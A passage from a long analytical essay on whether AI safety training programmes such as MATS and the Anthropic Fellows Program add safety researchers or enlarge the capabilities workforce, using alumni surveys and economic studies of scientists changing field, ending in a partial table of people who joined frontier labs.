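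Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the aim as expanding the pool of people who work in AI. Anthropic's launch announcement stated a narrower aim, to expand the pool of researchers working on safety and alignment. Someone who already trains recommendation systems for a shopping website adds to the number of safety researchers by becoming a fellow, but not to the number of people who work in AI. If they had been about to join Google DeepMind to work on capabilities, the fellowship would move them to safety work without changing the number of people at frontier labs.

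Applicants for the October 2025 cohort all took a timed test. If Anthropic used a cut-off score, it could probably estimate the effect simply by comparing where a few hundred people who scored just above and just below it work now. It does not seem to have published such an estimate.

### Google trained outsiders first

The idea of training outsiders predates Anthropic and came from outside AI safety. From 2016, the Google Brain Residency gave people a year of paid research alongside Google's staff, and was open to scientists and engineers with little background in deep learning.

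OpenAI started two programs in 2018. OpenAI Fellows, whose members included McCandlish, was a six-month apprenticeship for people from other technical fields. OpenAI Scholars gave stipends and mentors to people from underrepresented groups who wanted to learn deep learning. OpenAI later set up a residency as a route to a full-time job for researchers and engineers who were not yet working on AI.

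Google's residency is a better comparison than OpenAI's schemes. OpenAI gave safety as one reason for its existence, so its schemes aren't evidence that a lab without a safety mission would have trained outsiders. Google Brain had no such mission and still trained them, presumably because skilled researchers were scarce and it had the money to train more.

So this route into AI was not specific to safety, and Anthropic's residency probably admitted some people who could have joined Google's instead. But not every resident or fellow necessarily had that option, because places are few and an applicant who impresses one company may not impress another. Some people who thought AI was dangerous may also never have applied to Google, whose residency taught machine-learning research in general. The comparison is weakest for the safety stream of the Fellows Program, because Google's residency offered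 nothing much like it. Without Anthropic's programme, some fellows would have found another way into AI, but fewer would have ended up working on safety.

### Why the staff came

No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of how many of its staff joined because of safety concerns. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, has said that she has met effective altruists there but that effective altruism isn't a theme of the organisation. People can worry about AI without being effective altruists, so her remark can't be used to estimate how many staff joined because of safety.

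In the residency advert, Anthropic promised to match employees' donations of equity to charity three to one, on up to half of each employee's grant. This is worth most to people who already plan to give a lot away, so it is weak evidence that the company expected to hire quite a few of them. By July 2025 it was matching donations one to one, on up to a quarter of the grant. It may have had less need to attract donors by then, or its shares may have become too valuable to match so generously.

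Fortune, citing SignalFire data, reports that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Strong attachment to the mission could explain Anthropic's retention, but DeepMind's was almost as high, and it didn't present itself mainly as a safety company. Fortune attributes some of the enthusiasm for Anthropic to its status as a fashionable young start-up.

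If Anthropic wanted to know, it could ask new employees in their first week which other offers they had turned down.

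## MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in AI safety

MATS is a non-profit programme in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Students at Stanford started it in late 2021, and 446 people had taken part by early 2026. MATS has published more about its alumni's later careers than any frontier lab has about its staff's backgrounds. It has also asked one group of participants what they would have done without the programme.

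The programme is meant to produce safety researchers. Critics worry that it also produces capabilities researchers, because anyone who learns to run experiments on large models can use that skill to make those models more capable.

### A mentor, a stipend and a hard application

The first research programme had about five participants, including Ryan Kidd, the former physicist who now runs MATS with a colleague. By winter 2023–24 there were 63 participants. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026, making three a year.

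Fellows work full time on a research project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. In one large group of mentors, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch dozens of projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. After the main programme, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that about 75% continue into the extension.

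MATS paid scholars $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 the following winter, a cut that let it take about 18 more people. It paid fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026. It is offering the cohort that starts in January 2027 $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. That stipend is less than half of what Anthropic pays its own fellows.

Admission has become much harder. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers, or roughly 5%. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and scored the rest. On the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments, the score was:

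**0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills**

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. The top 600 or so applicants could then apply to particular mentors.

Suppose a physicist scores 10 out of 10 on everything except machine-learning engineering, where she scores 4. If her research counts as distant, her total is 6.95. A machine-learning student who scores 8 on everything, with directly relevant experience, gets 8. The formula favours people already close to AI over people changing field, even those who have done excellent research.

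Some mentors set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who nearly became a trader and has supervised about 60 scholars, asks applicants to spend around ten hours on a research problem and show him what they found. A physicist might do better on this test than on the formula.

### What participants would have done instead

According to MATS, the median scholar in 2023 was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. About 10% were undergraduates and about 10% postdocs. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is now 27, that about 20% have no bachelor's degree and that about 15% have a doctorate. The oldest recent fellow was between 55 and 60.

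These figures don't show how many fellows switched fields, because they put doctoral students in machine learning and in physics in the same category.

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have been doing if MATS did not exist. Twenty-four per cent said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

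Between 24% and 37% of the scholars would have been doing alignment research anyway, depending on how many gave both answers. For these people, MATS mainly provided supervision, money and colleagues. Without MATS, one scholar expected to be in an ordinary software job. Another thought of becoming a research engineer at an AI lab but doubted it was realistic. A third would have joined a rival fellowship, so MATS itself made little difference to that scholar, though training programmes as a group may have made more.

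The scholars answered before they knew how the programme would turn out, so success could not have influenced their answers, as it may for people looking back on a good career. But the question covered only one winter. Someone who would otherwise have spent it in classes might have joined a frontier lab two years later or gone back to physics.

### From 1 in 72 to 1 in 9

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Among respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for using an AI system safely even if it cannot be trusted), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. The rest, about a fifth, were doing something else.

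MATS also published an erratum about alumni on pretraining teams. The capabilities category contained one person, so moving two more into it would triple its share.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives a much higher figure, writing that MATS's career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. The commenter is evidently Kidd, since he writes of "our alumni" and revises an estimate from a post that Kidd wrote for MATS in 2023. He describes the data as longitudinal, meaning that they follow the same people over time, but does not say how many people they cover or what counts as a capabilities role.

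In the 2024 survey, the ratio of alumni in safety work to alumni in capabilities work was 56 to 1 if independent researchers count as safety staff, and 35 to 1 if they don't. One likely reason these ratios are higher than the later 8 to 1 is that alumni working on capabilities might well have ignored a survey from a safety programme. The response rate implies that 85 of about 157 alumni did not reply. Even if those 85 went into safety as often as the alumni who replied, having only 10% to 17% of them in capabilities work could have brought the true 2024 ratio down to 8 to 1.

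Another reason is that the survey reached many people soon after the programme, whereas the newer data could include people who took a safety job first and moved to capabilities later. People may also count their own work as safety more readily than MATS does. Someone who trains a model to follow instructions could honestly call that work alignment, while a person reading their job title might disagree.

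The newer ratio is probably closer to the truth. It seems to draw on more than one round of replies, and it makes MATS look worse than the figure the programme had already published.

MATS also often says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. On the podcast, Kidd applied this figure to all 446 alumni and included independent researchers living on grants. Elsewhere, MATS has limited the claim to people who finished before 2025. If 80% of all alumni work in safety, and the ratio of 8 to 1 holds for the same people, then about 10% work on capabilities. That would be about 45 people from the first nine cohorts, or five per cohort. In 2023, MATS called one to five capabilities researchers per cohort "very unlikely", though its cohorts were smaller then.

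MATS doesn't seem to have published a reliable figure for the share of its alumni who work at frontier labs. Without one, nobody can say how much the programme has enlarged those labs' workforce, because fellows who join non-profits such as Redwood Research don't add to it.

### Filling jobs and creating them

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what safety organisations needed. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, even where they had the money to hire. They therefore chose people who needed little supervision, and they relied heavily on references from researchers they knew. A fellowship helps them because they can watch a candidate work for three months before hiring.

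If supervision limits the number of junior posts, an alumnus who gets one probably displaces another junior applicant. Kidd is more optimistic, and told The Cognitive Revolution that managers have money and a clear need but cannot find people who meet their standard. In that case, a fellow whom MATS trains to that standard would fill a post that might otherwise have stayed empty. Both accounts can be true, because a shortage of supervisors is one reason the standard is so high.

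However, displacement is likely to become more common. Kidd cited an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. More people who reach the standard will be competing with each other.

Training newcomers also takes senior researchers' time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of the mentors who answered a survey said that an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects. A scholar's output in the first few months therefore partly replaces research that the mentor would have done.

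Some MATS alumni create jobs in AI safety by founding organisations. MATS says that around 10% of alumni have co-founded safety organisations or research teams, more than 30 in total. For example, Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research after taking part in MATS in early 2023. He had concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing models for it.

But MATS did not bring Hobbhahn into AI. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to a master's degree and a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and he had a grant for safety research before he joined MATS. The programme may have influenced what he founded and when, but he would very likely have worked on AI safety without it.

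### MATS's answer to its critics

MATS responded in 2023 to the complaint that it drew people into AI who would otherwise have stayed out. It first argued that most of its scholars would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway, because mentors tended to choose capable people already involved in the field.

MATS also argued that it attracted people who cared about catastrophic risk. It advertised mainly through AI safety groups, effective altruism forums and the 80,000 Hours job board. It paid much less than an industry internship and required applicants to know about AI safety already, both of which would put off people who only wanted a way into an AI company.

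Finally, MATS argued that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety had more easy discoveries left to make. If so, even a cohort that produced a few capabilities researchers would do more good than harm.

The argument about motives was fairly convincing in 2023. In a survey of alumni from around that time, 35% said they would have taken part for free. They answered after finding out how useful the programme was, and some had savings or jobs to go back to, but people who came for the money would not have said this.

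Joining MATS is less convincing evidence of concern about AI safety than it used to be, because the programme has changed. It has advertised on podcasts and sponsored NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It told applicants for summer 2026 that they did not need experience in AI safety, and the stipend is rising. The programme also offers regular meetings with researchers from the leading labs, which would appeal to an ambitious graduate with no interest in safety. Admitting only 5% of applicants helps mentors find able people but doesn't guarantee that they worry about AI.

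The first argument has also become harder to make. For the 2027 winter cohort, MATS says it is looking for people whom other routes might miss, including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. These people are the least likely to have entered AI anyway. Some would still have done so, since AI jobs are now plentiful and well paid, but if MATS is seeking out people whom the field has overlooked, it can't assume that the field would have found them.

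### Redirecting people or adding them

If most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, MATS redirects people within the field more than it brings new people in. This would weaken the arguments both for and against the programme, because some alumni who work on safety or capabilities might have done so without it.

How much credit is left for MATS depends on what kind of AI work the scholars would have done without it. The table uses invented figures for 100 alumni. In each case, 80 now work on safety, 10 on capabilities and 10 have left AI.

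| Without MATS | Safety | Capabilities | Outside AI | Effect of MATS on safety staff | Effect of MATS on capabilities staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most would have stayed out of AI | 10 | 5 | 85 | 70 more | 5 more |
| Most would have worked on capabilities | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 more | 50 fewer |
| Most would have worked on safety | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10 more | No change |

MATS does the most good in the second row, where it takes people away from capabilities work. In the third row, it hardly changes who works on what, though it may still make people better at their jobs or get them started sooner. The answers from winter 2023–24 suggest a mixture of the two, because without MATS many scholars would have been doing alignment research and about a fifth would have had other technology jobs. Those jobs were not necessarily capabilities work at a frontier lab, so the second row probably exaggerates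 the benefit.

The overlooked people whom MATS now wants are more like those in the first row. Training them would increase the number of safety researchers more, but there is also a real chance that it would add to capabilities staff.

### A better ratio and a larger capabilities workforce

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* defends MATS with a hypothetical example. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sent 500 people into each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500). The commenter considers this much better, and thinks an even split is far too pessimistic an assumption.

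The ratio of safety to capabilities staff improves, because safety staff grow by 50% and capabilities staff by only 5%. But if AI is dangerous, any growth in capabilities staff is a drawback. Whether the growth in safety staff outweighs it depends on what would make AI safe.

One possibility is that safety depends on how much research people finish before somebody builds a dangerous system. Suppose such a system takes W researcher-years of capabilities work. The time available is W divided by the number of capabilities researchers, so:

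**safety work finished in time = W × safety researchers / capabilities researchers**

On this view, the ratio is what matters. The table below shows the example with W at 100,000. The last column applies Kidd's ratio of 8 to 1 to the same 1,000 newcomers.

| | Before | Half go into each | 8 to 1 for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 10,000 | 10,500 | 10,111 |
| Safety researchers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,889 |
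| Years until a dangerous system | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Safety researcher-years by then | 10,000 | 14,300 | 18,700 |

With a half-and-half split, the dangerous system arrives almost six months sooner, but safety researchers have done 43% more work by then. In reality, gaining or losing capabilities researchers would probably change the arrival date by less, because progress also depends on computing power. The example also assumes that all 1,000 people are new to AI, which most MATS scholars probably are not.

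The main need may instead be time. Governments may need years to agree on rules, and some research has to be done in order, so 1,500 people cannot finish it much faster than 1,000. In that case, the 5% growth in capabilities staff matters more than the better ratio. MATS has said that if dangerous AI is further away, careful research done in sequence makes more sense than rapid growth. It chose to have many people work in parallel partly because it expected AI to advance quickly.

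Kidd's opinions partly support both views. He told The Cognitive Revolution that competition between the labs is reckless and that slowing it down is ultimately a job for governments, which would make extra months valuable. But he thinks governments will need ready-to-use technical solutions, and that cheap ones are more likely to be adopted.

A third view, from a commenter on the essay, is that most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field, and that people do more good by helping others understand what is happening with AI. If so, 500 more safety researchers would not make up for even a small increase in capabilities staff, unless some of them did this explaining instead.

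### How many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets

In the simple model, a 1% increase in safety staff also roughly cancels a 1% increase in capabilities staff. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, adding 10 safety researchers offsets adding 100 capabilities researchers. This ratio of 1 to 10 is at the top of the range of 5 to 10 capabilities researchers per safety researcher that MATS gave in 2023.

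Kidd now puts the figure closer to 100, though he says that 10 "isn't crazy". He gives no reason for the change in the comment. The model would produce 100 only if the capabilities workforce were 100 times as large as the safety workforce, or if newcomers to safety were unusually productive compared with their colleagues. The rate should fall as the safety field grows, unless capabilities work grows just as fast.

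MATS compared typical scholars with typical capabilities researchers, but alumni who work on capabilities may be far from typical. Someone good enough for MATS could end up on a pretraining team at a frontier lab, where one person can advance AI much more than the median researcher, who may work on image generation. At the 2023 rate, there were eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, and those eight would offset 40 to 80 typical capabilities researchers. The one in capabilities would need to have more effect than all of those researchers to cancel out the eight. At the newer rate, that alumnus would need to have more effect than 800 typical researchers.

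Neither estimate of the exchange rate between safety and capabilities researchers makes much difference to whether MATS does more good than harm. The programme has eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, so its benefits would outweigh its harms even if one safety researcher offset only one capabilities researcher. It matters much more whether the safety alumni reduce risk at all, and whether they also make AI more capable.

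Kidd accepts that they do, and told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". Like 80,000 Hours, he gives human feedback as an example, but he is undecided whether that work was worth it and thinks somebody else would soon have done it.

If a typical safety researcher speeds up AI a fifth as much as a capabilities researcher does, eight safety researchers have the same effect as 1.6 capabilities researchers, which is more than the one alumnus who openly went into capabilities work. In that case, the programme's main contribution to capabilities would come from people the career data count as safety staff, though the programme could still be worthwhile.

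Counting people equally also misses the few who have very large effects. Another commenter on the essay argues that efforts to recruit people to work on catastrophic risks led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have done serious harm overall. The essay's author replies that anyone who blames those efforts for the labs should also credit them with the wider movement to prevent an AI catastrophe. The author also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier ones may have, because so much money and talent now go into AI for other reasons.

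That seems right for an ordinary alumnus, who is one of many applicants in the industry. It is less reassuring about founders, who can raise some of that money themselves.

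## What research on scientists who change field has found

Most personal histories of changing field come from people who did it and prospered, so they can't show how hard it usually is. Economists have studied larger groups: biomedical scientists deciding whether to apply for a grant, American mathematicians facing a sudden wave of Soviet arrivals, and scientists whose pay rose with government spending. Their evidence comes from applications, publications and wages rather than people's memories of their motives.

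None of these people worked at frontier labs, and the biomedical scientists and mathematicians mostly changed topic within their discipline instead of leaving it. Applying the results to a physicist who joins Anthropic therefore takes some guesswork.

### The price of a small change of direction

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, usually lets scientists propose their own ideas. Sometimes it sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and scientists compete for the money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

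In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) explains that he estimated the cost of changing topic from the money on offer, how closely the topic matched each scientist's earlier work, and who chose to apply. Suppose that scientists who already work near a topic apply for $2 million as readily as scientists further away apply for $3 million. It then takes about $1 million more to attract the scientists who are further away. The real calculation also has to allow for the competition applicants expect, but the reasoning is similar.

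Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is a common amount of change in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. In his working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take an extra $1 million a year, although he described such a change as qualitatively small.

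How closely a topic matched scientists' earlier work affected whether they applied much more than the money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also asked whether the grants changed what the winners did. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. Kaplan was apparently right to tell Open Philanthropy in 2016 that ordinary grants rarely change a scientist's direction, at least for long.

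The $4 million is research funding that the scientist can't spend personally, so it isn't comparable to a salary. Some of the difficulty of changing direction also comes from running a laboratory, whose staff and equipment suit the old topic, and a theorist who needs only a laptop has less to replace. On the other hand, an NIH applicant who changes topic keeps the same job and colleagues, while a physicist who joins a frontier lab often gives up both.

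### Why a fellowship can cost so much less

Myers knew of no grant from a major agency meant simply to help scientists change their laboratories' focus. The AI residencies and fellowships come closer than most research grants, because they pay people partly to learn. They are also cheap. A four-month Anthropic fellowship in 2026 cost the company about $67,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing, together roughly 3% of Myers's $4 million.

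One reason is that the programmes mostly attract people who have little to give up or have nearly decided to move. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, use a simple rule to describe such decisions, which for a move into AI becomes:

**value of working in AI − value of staying > cost of switching**

Changing field involves learning new skills and finding new collaborators. In deciding whether to move, scientists may consider pay, how interesting the work is and, if they are worried about catastrophe, the good it might do.

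Suppose moving is worth $200,000 to each of three people, after allowing for everything they would give up, and their switching costs are $100,000, $250,000 and $2 million. The first will move without help. A fellowship worth $67,000 reduces the second person's cost to $183,000, so that person moves too. The third, perhaps a professor with a large laboratory, still does not move. The fellowship changed only the second person's decision, though the first may also apply for it and later credit it for their career in AI.

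The second person was also fairly close to moving without help. A better job offer or another impressive model might have led them to move a year later. So a small stipend can bring someone into the field, but often it may only get them there somewhat sooner.

This rule also helps explain Kaplan's delay between 2016 and 2019. AI presumably became more valuable to him as the models improved. He also gave up less than it looks, because he could try the new field with OpenAI before leaving the old one.

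### Early-career scientists and the exceptions

If switching fields gets harder as a career advances, most scientists who switch should be early in their careers. The physicists and neuroscience-minded researchers in this history broadly fit this pattern. Bricken was a doctoral student, Cubuk and Lindsey had recently finished their doctorates, and McCandlish, Yao and Jermyn came from temporary research posts. The exceptions were Kaplan, who had a faculty job; Batson, who had spent seven years in biology; and Adam Brown, who had held posts at Princeton and Stanford.

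But this would be expected even if switching had no drawbacks. Early-career scientists are numerous, their contracts end every few years, and many have to find another job anyway. To separate the effect of drawbacks from that of opportunity, researchers would need to compare professors and postdocs who received similar offers from an AI lab, and the lab would have to disclose who declined.

Borjas and Doran used the publication records of American mathematicians to see who changed topic after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States. Experienced and highly productive mathematicians were less likely to switch than younger or less productive ones. The difficulty of switching could explain this, but the ablest mathematicians lost less time between papers when they did switch. Borjas and Doran therefore think it more likely that the ablest stayed because they gained the most from having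 talented Soviet colleagues.

That is encouraging for labs that want to hire established physicists, because it suggests that exceptional people may be able to learn a new subject fairly quickly once they want to. A lab has to give them a good enough reason, and the belief that AI is dangerous could be one for some of them.

Similarity to earlier work also helps explain some moves. Bricken's work on sparsity was already close to Anthropic's. Yao's move from black holes to reinforcement learning was a much bigger change of topic, but he thought the experimental regularities in AI resembled those of early physics. A measure based on subject matter would not capture that similarity.

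### What newcomers lose at first

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers and patents tended to have. For papers, they measured this distance by comparing the journals a new paper cited with those its authors had cited before. They also found this "pivot penalty" in research on COVID-19, which is perhaps the closest parallel to a move made out of concern about a danger.

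In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the authors had neglected the possible benefits of pivoting. The reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure the distance of a pivot.

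An outsider whom nobody in the new field knows may also gain citations slowly. In that case, part of the penalty would reflect less attention rather than worse work. That part should matter less at a company, where colleagues can test an idea directly on a model.

The American mathematicians who moved to unfamiliar topics took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed where they had experience. The delay was longest for those who faced the strongest Soviet competition, and Borjas and Doran suggest this was because too many of them were trying to enter the same neighbouring topics at once.

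The pivot penalty can be large on average even though the physicists who worked on scaling laws seem to be an exception. They moved a long way from quantum gravity and holography and soon produced some of the most influential work in AI. They are remembered because they succeeded, whereas a physicist who spent two years at a lab without producing anything notable would probably get little attention.

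The team also had experienced machine-learning engineers to learn from, but its rule for dividing compute between model size and text turned out to be wrong. The physicists' inexperience doesn't fully explain the error, since team members from within machine learning missed it too.

The penalty for changing field was probably smaller in large language models around 2019 than in an old discipline such as algebraic geometry, where a newcomer has to catch up with people who have studied it for decades. Hardly anyone then had much experience of training very large language models, but by 2026 thousands of people did. A physicist who moves now starts further behind colleagues than Kaplan did, though with better courses, tools and documentation.

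A headcount therefore somewhat overstates what newcomers add to the workforce at first. In a hypothetical case where newcomers do half as much useful work as insiders in the first year and catch up in the second, 100 newcomers add as much as 50 insiders in the first year and 100 in the second. The studies of pivots measure the impact of papers and patents, so they can't provide real figures for engineers who write training code.

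### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

The best-documented case of newcomers entering a research field began with the collapse of the Soviet Union. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) identified 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. That was equal to only about 1% of the number of American mathematicians in their study (29,392), but before 1992 the newcomers had published an average of 17.8 papers each, compared with 6.7 for the Americans.

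The Soviet Union and the United States had specialised in different subjects during decades of isolation. Soviet mathematicians had published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians hadn't chosen their subjects to avoid Soviet competition. Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose subjects attracted many newcomers with those whose subjects attracted few, before and after 1992.

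Americans who shared the Soviets' interests published less. Someone whose pattern of research perfectly matched the Soviet one lost an estimated 0.13 papers a year relative to someone whose pattern was unrelated. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. Few people were at either extreme, so the typical loss was much smaller.

Some stopped publishing altogether. A perfect match raised the chance of stopping at any given point in a career by about 50%. It roughly tripled the chance for mathematicians with less than ten years' experience and had no clear effect on more experienced ones. Young mathematicians at institutions that hired an émigré were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move, usually to a less productive institution. Tenure presumably protected many of the older mathematicians.

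Borjas and Doran then compared the Americans' output with two estimates of what it would have been without the Soviet arrivals.

| Papers a year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, expected without the arrivals | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Americans, actual | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Difference in the total | −236 | +284 |

For the shorter period, they projected the Americans' publication patterns from before 1992 forward and found that the Americans lost more papers than the émigrés added. For the longer period, they used their estimate of how the arrivals affected mathematicians in different subjects. They found that the émigrés added 433 papers a year while the Americans lost 149, so about two thirds of the émigrés' output was a net addition. Neither net change is statistically significant.

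Two thirds would be within Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs per entrant, but the figure measures papers rather than jobs, and its margin of error is too wide to confirm his range. The study's strongest result is that the people displaced were mostly young and worked on the same subjects as the newcomers. If AI is similar, a physicist hired by a frontier lab is more likely to displace another recent graduate than an established researcher.

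### Jobs, attention and computing power

American mathematics departments could not grow much to make room for the émigrés. In the academic year 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty, and unemployment among new mathematics doctorates reached 12%. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help the émigrés settle into American mathematics, but all of them refused. Federal funding for university mathematics, adjusted for inflation, fell slightly during the 1990s.

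By contrast, a frontier lab that doubles its staff in a year can hire both the physicist and the engineer who would otherwise have got the job, and investors have been far more willing to pay for AI than foundations were to pay for mathematicians. The American losses in mathematics are therefore probably a poor guide to how many people lose AI jobs to newcomers. They are a better guide to AI safety posts at small non-profits, where funding and the supply of senior supervisors limit the number of places.

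Borjas and Doran point out that, besides jobs, newcomers compete for the attention of leading researchers, who can read only so much. Frontier AI researchers also compete for computing power. A lab can hire 100 people without dismissing anyone and still gain much less than 100 people's worth of research, because everyone waits longer to run experiments.

Newcomers may also have helped some of the people who worked with them. Among American mathematicians whose work closely resembled the Soviets', those who never wrote a paper with an émigré produced roughly a fifth fewer highly cited papers after 1992, while those who did showed no such fall. The collaboration may not have caused the difference, because better mathematicians may have found it easier to attract Soviet co-authors. Still, the pattern fits the history of scaling laws, where physicists and engineers wrote papers together instead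 of working on rival projects.

### Displacement from one topic to another

Borjas and Doran found that the American mathematicians who kept publishing tended to leave the subjects that received many émigrés, and that new American mathematicians avoided those subjects for about two decades. A topic can therefore gain less research than its newcomers produce, because they push some of its existing researchers elsewhere.

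Something similar could happen inside a frontier lab. Suppose that 100 safety-motivated scientists take interpretability jobs, and 40 researchers who would have taken those jobs work on model training instead. The lab would have 60 more safety researchers and 40 more capabilities researchers than it would have had otherwise. A survey of the newcomers would not show the increase in capabilities researchers, because all 100 newcomers would be doing safety work.

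Displacement can also work in the other direction. A physicist who joins a pretraining team might free an existing engineer to work on evaluations. The usual direction depends on what the displaced people would rather do, and most technical people at frontier labs probably have more opportunities in capabilities work. Such displacement was likely rare in early interpretability, when few other people wanted the jobs.

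### Whether money buys researchers or raises

Most research money is spent on salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argued that when the American government spends more on R&D, a significant fraction of the new money goes into raises for people already doing the work. He attributed this to a quite inelastic supply of scientists and engineers, which means that higher pay attracts few extra ones.

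Using data from a national survey of workers, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that treat all the extra spending as extra research may therefore be 30% to 50% too high. For example, if a budget grows by 10% and pay rises by 4%, it pays for only about 6% more work.

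The raises also affect employers that get none of the money. If the government is bidding for electrical engineers, a computer company has to pay its own engineers more and may then do less research. AI companies plausibly put the same pressure on universities and safety non-profits, which can't easily match what a pretraining job pays.

*Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article about Goolsbee's findings, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the raises. If they could easily have become aeronautical engineers, enough should have switched to hold down pay in aeronautics and raise it in their own fields. The gap persisted, which suggests that changing specialism was hard, though it could also mean that defence employers wanted experience that few outsiders had.

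If the supply of frontier AI workers responded as little to pay as in Goolsbee's account, each safety-motivated newcomer would add nearly one worker to the total, while a founder's new posts would add little unless they attracted people whom money alone would not. That account probably fitted AI better in 2019 than it does now. Training a physicist takes many years, but Anthropic thought in 2021 that a capable software engineer with the right mathematics could prepare for a job in a few months. Such engineers far outnumber the staff of frontier labs. As more of them have come to see AI as an ordinary, well-paid career, supply should have become more responsive to pay, and each safety-motivated newcomer should now add less to the total. Experienced leaders of large training runs are still scarce, however, and Goolsbee's account may still hold for them.

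### AI researchers who would seem to have retired

Borjas and Doran could track mathematicians because the American Mathematical Society gives every author a unique number and assigns each paper to a subject. Papers are a less reliable record of people at frontier labs. In their 2012 study, they counted a mathematician who stopped publishing as "retired" from the year of the last paper. A study of physicists leaving for AI that used the same rule would misclassify some of its most important cases, because it would count a physicist who stopped publishing to train Claude as having given up research.

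Payroll or tax records would show that person's move to Anthropic. They would also show whether rejected applicants found work at another AI company, which papers and interviews with successful employees cannot show reliably. They would not distinguish safety work from capabilities work, since both kinds of researcher can have the title Member of Technical Staff.

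## How many people the switches added

The table below lists fourteen of the people whose moves are best documented. Only four of them clearly joined a frontier lab because of AI risk. "Filled" means the person took a job at an existing lab, and "created" means the person co-founded Anthropic. The last column rates the evidence about what each person would otherwise have done.

| Person | Stated motive | Likely alternative | Work at frontier labs | Seat | Evidence |
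|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Faster progress in biology | AI research at another company | Safety, scaling, GPT-3 | Filled, then created | Fairly strong |
| Jared Kaplan | AI's importance, friends, boredom | Another AI job, perhaps later | Scaling laws, GPT-3 | Filled, then created | Fairly strong |
| Sam McCandlish | Unclear | Physics, finance or data science | Scaling laws | Filled, then created | Weak |
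| Tom Brown | Safety | Start-ups | Engineering for GPT-3 | Filled, then created | Moderate |
| Daniela Amodei | Mission and colleagues | Public health or technology | Management, policy | Filled, then created | Weak |
| Jack Clark | AI's importance | Reporting on AI | Policy | Filled, then created | Moderate |
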